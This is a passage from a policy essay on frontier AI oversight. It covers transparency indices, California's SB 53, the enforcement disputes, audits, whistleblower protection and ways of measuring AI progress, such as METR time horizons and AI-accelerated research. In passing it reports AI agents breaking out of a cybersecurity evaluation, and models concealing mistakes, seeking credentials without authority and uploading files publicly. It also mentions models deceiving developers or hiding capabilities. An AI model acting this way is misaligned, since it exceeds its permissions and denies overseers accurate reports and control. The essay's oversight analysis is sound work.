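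The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at several American universities have compiled since 2023, measures how much AI companies disclose. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the current one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four cover a model's inputs, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

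The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

The fall was probably smaller than it looks. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74 percent the year before to 30 percent. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

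The index is a baseline for judging SB 53 because it covers companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the law passed. It covers much more than catastrophic risk, but its findings on testing are the most relevant here. Most companies published risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers.

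The nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the difficulty of the subject does not fully explain the low scores. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

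SaferAI's staff had helped devise the standard they applied. Readers who think nuclear safety is the wrong model for AI will care less about the scores. The study measured what companies promised, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

The second study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), tested whether companies tell readers what they change. It traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Companies failed to identify 64 percent of the changes clearly. They omitted 30 percent of all changes entirely, and for about 34 percent they mentioned the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction.

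Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. A weakening isn't always bad, since dropping a useless test counts as one, but readers can hardly judge the reason for a change they don't know about.

These figures call for some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded the entries independently. Repeated runs of the model gave mostly the same results, which shows that its coding was consistent but not that it was correct.

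The finding still exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, but the company can do so in general terms without listing what it altered. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list each change. A marked-up copy of the old text would do much of this with almost no extra work, and Anthropic has published one for every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. It has been less open with the separate framework it wrote for compliance. That framework's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic withdrew the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

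### Complaints and enforcement

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework by releasing the model without extra safeguards against it deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards for a model with a "high" cyber rating.

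OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

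The complaint got further than most disclosures allow because the framework was specific enough for an outsider to find a possible breach. It then stalled on a fact that outsiders could not check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. If a company can successfully defend itself by arguing that its framework is ambiguous, the law rewards vague drafting. A legislature could reverse that incentive by having courts interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies.

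California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public lawsuit or fine under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December, though there may be a confidential inquiry. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear about when a company has violated its own framework, and probably only a court case or an amendment will settle that.

The July attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Two of the statute's four definitions of a critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that broke out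 of a cybersecurity evaluation meet that definition.

In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general warned the company that they intended to take "decisive action to protect our citizens". They do not need a frontier AI law to start an investigation, because they have general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said later in August that the law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also hold back the company's competitors. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months that it had not reported publicly before. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, these included models concealing mistakes, seeking credentials they had no authority to use and uploading files to the public internet. OpenAI described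 this reporting as voluntary, which suggests that much of what a safety researcher would want to know falls below the legal threshold for reporting.

The European Commission is not publicly known to have fined any developer of general-purpose models in the four months since it gained the power to do so. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge enforcement. The Commission can also request documents without announcing it.

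California's first official figures should arrive soon, because SB 53 requires yearly reports from January 1, 2027. The emergency office must report anonymised totals for critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that there were no serious incidents, that companies did not report those that happened, or that the definition excluded them. Governor Newsom's administration has already proposed measures beyond disclosure. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the administration's November recommendations include safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

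### What restaurants and factories can teach

Disclosure has a longer record outside AI. The best-known success is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying letter grades in their windows in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those elsewhere in California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that grading had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

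In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader retested that estimate with more hospital data and a second set of records, on illnesses that doctors must report. They concluded that the evidence did not support it. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Other Southern California counties showed the same apparent benefit, although none had changed its grading.

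This removes the strongest evidence that grades prevented illness, though it doesn't prove that grades are useless. Inspection scores improved, and for 16 years many people counted that as part of a public health success. People could make the same mistake when measuring AI disclosure, because frameworks could get longer and model cards fuller without making any model safer.

Chemical pollution is a closer parallel, since the people at risk are often neighbours rather than customers. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the first figures came out in 1989. James Hamilton (1995) found that publicly traded companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut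 their emissions more than others in their industries. Total reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

Part of that fall happened only on paper. A factory must report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so its reported releases can drop to zero when its use falls just below that amount. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with government air monitor readings and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions companies reported. The figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially suspicious.

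Frontier AI involves fewer companies than either case. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight. The small number makes some things easier, because a few specialists can read every framework and one critical article reaches all the investors and job candidates who matter. A dishonest small company also can't hide among thousands of others.

But with only a handful of companies, researchers have no good comparison group and won't be able to estimate the effect of SB 53 as Hamilton did for pollution. Customers have few alternatives, and a business that needs the best coding model may buy it regardless of what is in the developer's framework. AI risk also has no common unit like the pound of lead, and no equivalent of the independent pollution monitor at a plant's fence. The pollution studies suggest that investors respond to comparable numbers and that companies' own numbers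 need checking. To get a response from investors, an AI disclosure law should therefore require every developer to report some results from the same tests, and let an outsider repeat a sample of those tests.

### What an auditor needs to see, and who should pay

An auditor needs access to records to check whether a company followed its framework, and technical judgment to decide whether the framework is good enough. A financial audit firm could probably confirm that the right person approved a release, but it would need specialists to judge whether the test for biological-weapons risk behind the approval was sound.

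Public documents are not enough for either task. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the important facts about models that a company uses internally into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For an auditor these translate into fairly specific requests:

- **Capabilities:** the raw results of every dangerous-capability test, including failed and abandoned ones, and access to a version of the model without refusals.
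- **Usage:** records of what the model's agents did inside the company and what they had permission to touch.
- **Mitigations:** a chance to attack the safeguards, as well as the company's own results from doing so.
- **Governance:** the advice that decision-makers received before a release, any objections, and private interviews with staff.

Of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires audits, which will be yearly from 2028. Senator Wiener predicted in February that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

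The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). Under the ordinary system, each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

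Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than rechecking a pollution reading, because whether a safeguard is adequate often has no right answer. The conflict of interest could easily be worse too. If four firms audited two developers each, losing one client would cost a firm half its audit income. A state could copy the Gujarat design by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and rotating them every few years. Developers would keep the right to object to an auditor that also works for a rival. Large companies could easily afford this, but the difficulty is finding enough qualified people who do not already depend on the industry.

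Licensing sets a minimum standard for the people who check disclosures. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes two such laws that California passed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before carrying out a covered audit, meet rules on independence and transparency, and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency, which also handles the register, to write rules for "independent verification organizations", which check whether AI systems meet laws and standards.

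Neither law adds the audit duty that SB 53 lacks, so California will have rules for auditors before it requires frontier developers to hire one. Illinois has the reverse problem, since its audits start a year before California's auditor rules apply. Registration is also little evidence of skill, because an auditor can be independent, keep perfect records and still miss a model's ability to help make a pathogen. A licensing body could test for skill by checking whether candidates find a known hidden flaw in a model.

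### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and sees decisions as staff make them, whereas a yearly auditor reconstructs them afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

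This is better access than any US law requires. But it brings the evaluators close to the people they are judging, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. An outsider should check whether the evaluators can publish without permission, whether they can tell a regulator what they find, and what happens if the company removes them early. Requiring the company to announce any early removal, alongside the evaluators' own account, would make it difficult to dismiss them quietly.

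Around the same time, the White House chose a voluntary approach for the whole industry. On September 29, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

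Under the timetable that officials and companies agreed to on December 3, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check against. Each company also picks its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that AI companies had kept previous voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, which matters far more for catastrophic risk. Still, public promises can gain some legal force. A company that falsely claims to follow the accord could be sued for deceiving customers or investors, and California can enforce a promise that the company copies into its SB 53 framework.

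### Whistleblowers

Employees can know about tests that their company hasn't published. SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they report that the developer has violated the act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

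Whistleblowers can sue to enforce the protection, but nobody else can bring a private claim under the act, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that a court can award the employee's legal fees.

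But a "covered employee" is only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors, advisers, staff of outside testing firms, and an engineer on the product team who happens to find a concealed test result. California's general whistleblower law protects ordinary employees who report a breach of the law, but not those who report a danger that is legal. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower section.

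The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would cover employees, former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology. They would not have to show that 50 people might die. Anyone who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

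The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to make people give up these rights. This is a practical concern because OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned, until Vox exposed the practice in 2024.

SB 53 does not protect a contractor from being fired for reporting a copy of a model's weights on an unsecured server, but the federal bill would. Neither would guarantee that the official who receives the report understands it.

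### Reading one framework line by line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because people have argued over it. The April 2025 version, which was in force when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, defines a "high" and a "critical" level for each kind of dangerous ability it tracks.

| What the framework says | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will publish the scope and results of its tests for major releases, and its reasons for deploying | Yes. Anyone can look for the document, though redaction may limit what it contains |
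| OpenAI will review the framework at least once a year | An auditor can. A review that changes nothing may leave no public trace |
| An internal safety group advises, and the company's leadership decides | An auditor can, from the group's records |
| A model at the "high" level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment | An auditor can confirm that safeguards exist. Whether they are sufficient is a matter of opinion |
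| A model is "high" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | Only partly. Skilled testers with access could gather evidence, but the framework sets no score |
| A model is "high" in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant, compared with 2024 | Hardly. It would take reliable data on researchers' productivity before and after |
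| OpenAI will use outside evaluators for deeper testing "when available and feasible" | No. The company decides when the condition applies |
| OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and will say so publicly | The announcement, yes. The accompanying judgment that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, no |

Most of the statements that outsiders can check are about paperwork, while those that determine whether a dangerous model is released depend on the company's judgment. Some of that judgment is unavoidable, because nobody knows exactly which test score makes a model dangerous, and a precise threshold could be wrong. But OpenAI could replace its promise about outside evaluators with one that a journalist could check in an afternoon: at least one named outside group will test every model at the "high" level for ten working days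 before release, and may publish its findings.

The legal status of these statements has also changed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties, and said the Preparedness Framework would continue to include internal practices that go beyond them. The new document is OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53, so California may no longer be able to fine the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one. Anyone checking a developer's safety promises should first find out which document the company has designated under the law, and then look for promises that appear only in its more ambitious document.

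## Monitoring how fast AI is advancing

Legislators need someone to take the same measurements of AI capabilities repeatedly and compare the results. Otherwise they can't tell whether progress has sped up since the last hearing, or predict how capable the best models will be when their bill takes effect. Safety frameworks and audits don't provide this information because each covers one company at one moment.

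Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments track AI progress themselves. They argued that officials use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI from occasional expert meetings, which was too slow. One precedent they cited was a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed between demographic groups. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously, follow AI research through publications and benchmarks, and use the results as an early warning.

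They also predicted what would happen if governments didn't. Companies would release harmful products that officials had no tools to deal with, surprised policymakers would legislate in a hurry, and private funding would go to measurements that suited commercial interests. June's improvised export controls on Fable 5 fit the second prediction well, although they were an executive action, not a law. The third prediction is only partly right, because many of the best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

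Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test AI systems that any customer could buy, and expressly did not ask for access to companies' internal information. This part of their proposal is now outdated, because in 2026 some of the most important evidence concerns models that no customer can use.

### What a government could track

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
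| Training computation | how much a developer is putting into a model, often before the model is finished | better training methods, and abilities that come from giving a model more time or tools |
| Capability tests | whether a model can do a specific thing, such as exploit a software flaw | anything outside the test, and differences between models that all score near 100% |
| Length of tasks completed | a trend across many models, in a unit that non-specialists understand | work that is hard to score, or that depends on knowing the workplace |
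| AI's share of AI research | whether progress may be about to speed up | outsiders can rarely check it, and it is hard to separate AI's contribution from its users' |
| Real-world use | effects on jobs, businesses and public services | dangerous models with few users, such as Mythos in April |

These measures become available at different times. A developer can report planned computation months before a model exists, but tests require a working model, and usage figures come only after release. An agency concerned with employment can wait for usage figures, while one concerned with cyberattacks needs earlier measures.

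*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends that governments focus particularly on research automation and other dangerous capabilities. It argues that they need warning before developers build systems so capable that officials would have to monitor how people run them, such as those that can automate AI research. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often miss important abilities.

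### Task length and the limits of the test

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff calculate it:

1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. Where they have no reliable times, they use estimates.
2. They have the AI attempt each task six times.
3. They fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

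For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in January 2026, which means METR would expect it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The model usually finishes much faster than a person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it works alone. It also doesn't show that the model can do any five-hour job, because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are also self-contained, so the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project.

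In its January revision of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. This suggests that progress has sped up, but the figures depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks and its testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

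METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new task set as "now nearly saturated". In May, METR warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

A simplified version of the curve shows why this matters. Let *h* be the model's horizon and *t* the time a task takes a person:

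chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

If all 31 long tasks took eight hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 21 of them (67 percent), and a model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed on about 25 (80 percent). The second model's horizon is twice as long, but it would succeed on only about four more tasks, and a few faulty tasks or lucky guesses could erase that difference.

METR addressed this on November 20 by adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of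 tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Cyber tests and combined scores

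Britain's AISI applies the same idea to hacking, where it is usually easy to check whether an exploit worked. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon, a stricter measure than the 50 percent one, at 4.2 months. For a government worried about another Mythos, the cyber series is more relevant than a general one. Its main weakness is that test networks seldom have staff who notice and respond to intruders, so a high score may overstate what the model could do against a well-defended company.

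The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can add harder tests as models master the old ones without starting a new series. It estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

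Points on the index have no practical meaning by themselves, but they can be compared with task length. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. Both rates are close to METR's own trend, but they don't independently confirm it, because the conversion comes from METR's data. A health ministry also can't tell from a ten-point rise whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

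The International AI Safety Report reviews existing evidence and doesn't run its own tests. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it with the backing of about 30 countries. The report gives governments a common account of what is known and disputed, but a yearly review can quickly go out of date. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Mythos.

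### AI's share of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, past trends become a poor guide to future progress. The size of that speedup is therefore the measure governments most need, but it is also the hardest for them to check, and the best figures come from the developers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI labs to track and publish such indicators.

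Anthropic let a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, work inside the company from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

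Both the size and the cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but calls this a guess. It also acknowledges that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

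Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the two numbers could both be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why:

1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve much more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if methods had supplied two thirds of past progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they had supplied half, three times.
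2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, a threefold gain in methods with no extra computation requires a ninefold gain in researchers' work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the necessary gain keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

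So an official who hears that AI has made a company's engineers ten times as productive should not conclude that its models are improving ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and her result depends on the assumption in the second step. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

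Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost anything.

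Public tests would not have revealed the acceleration either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the acceleration rests on unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The company's public account was also too cautious. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

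### What happens during an 18-month bill

If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows over 18 months by a factor of:

2^(18 ÷ d)

Suppose that the best model can complete five-hour tasks when legislators introduce a bill, and that the law takes effect 18 months later.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Task length when the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 6 times | 30 hours |
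| 4 months | about 23 times | 113 hours |
| 3.6 months | 32 times | 160 hours |

The seven-month figure is METR's long-run trend since 2019, and the other two are close to its recent trends. When the law takes effect, models would be able to do most of a week's work under the first figure and a month's work under the last.

Suppose the drafters expect the length of tasks that AI models can complete to double every seven months. They write duties for models that can complete 30-hour tasks, so that the law will cover the best models from its first day. If the doubling time is actually four months, models will pass 30 hours in about the tenth month, while the bill is still in committee. By the time the law takes effect, it may cover many ordinary products, and its safeguards may be too weak for the best models. If the doubling time is 14 months, no model will reach 30 hours until a year and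 a half after the law takes effect.

Nobody knows the doubling time in advance, so legislators can't choose a fixed threshold that is sure to stay appropriate. They can let an agency move the threshold within limits, or require a review every six months. They can also write duties that don't depend on a level of ability, such as a duty to report test results. A longer horizon does not mean a proportional rise in danger, so a rule that was right for five-hour tasks is not necessarily 23 times too weak for 113-hour ones.

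### Legal channels for information

The abandoned US reporting rule would have given officials notice before training began. The Commerce Department proposed it in September 2024 under a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the government collect information about industries important to defence. Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to do the same. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

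The rule would have shown officials where the industry was heading without requiring them to approve anything. But reporting depended on the amount of computation used, so the rule would have missed a model whose abilities came from better methods. It also didn't directly require companies to report how much AI was speeding up their research. That information mattered less in 2024, but a new version should require it. It would be better for Congress to pass a statute than for the government to revive the old legal basis, which was contested and which a new president could stop using on the first day in office.

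The EU has a working channel under the AI Act:

1. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the computation threshold for "systemic risk".
2. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model the Commission hasn't classified meets the conditions for systemic risk.
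3. On its own initiative or at the panel's request, the Commission can use its August 2026 power to demand documents from the developer.
4. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
5. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The panel matters because its members can raise a concern before officials notice it. But an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the experts have no right to examine a model themselves. It is also less clear how far these powers apply to models that a company uses only internally and has not put on the European market. That is a serious gap if unreleased models are driving the acceleration.

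A confidential reporting duty would answer much of McCandlish's objection, since officials would see the evidence but rivals could not use it to guide their own work. Congress can also use its existing subpoena power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. But a subpoena would produce only one report, and monitoring requires a new one every few months.

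### Turning a measurement into a decision

A measurement is more likely to change policy if officials have agreed in advance which results would matter. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Those countries may be unable to produce a warning themselves, even though they have an office to receive one.

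Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold shows how hard it is to write such triggers. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed this early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

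Anthropic and its critics can disagree about whether the company has met the threshold because the threshold does not specify how certain the evidence must be. The central estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold of two, but the confidence interval extends from well below two to well above it. The choice of baseline also matters, because a slow period before the acceleration makes the increase look larger. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold.

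A government trigger should settle these points beforehand. Here is one possible design, with invented figures:

1. **Condition.** Two testing bodies independently estimate that a model can complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time. The central estimates count, not the ends of the range.
2. **Notice.** The director of the government AI institute tells the responsible minister, the cybersecurity agency and a legislative committee within three days. The developer has a week to dispute the result.
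3. **Automatic response.** The institute repeats the test and sends the developer a formal request for information.
4. **Decision.** If the result holds, the minister must within 30 days either propose a binding measure or publish the reasons for not doing so.
5. **Expiry.** Any temporary measure lapses after six months unless the legislature renews it.

The automatic steps are cheap and reversible, while the expensive step needs a decision by someone accountable. The duty to publish reasons makes it harder for a minister to ignore the warning. But the trigger covers only hacking, so biological weapons and research automation would need their own.

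Triggers should also prompt governments to reconsider rules when progress slows. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their programme would become redundant if progress levelled off and transformative AI was clearly not close. A legislature could, for example, review the reporting duties it has imposed if the main measures did not grow significantly for two years.

### False alarms and false reassurance

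Even a good test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two thirds of the alarms will be false. If the institute retests those 28 models with the same error rates, the second test will flag about 8 dangerous models and 2 safe ones, which is why the institute should repeat a test before restricting anything. The second test helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, so a different team should run it with different tasks.

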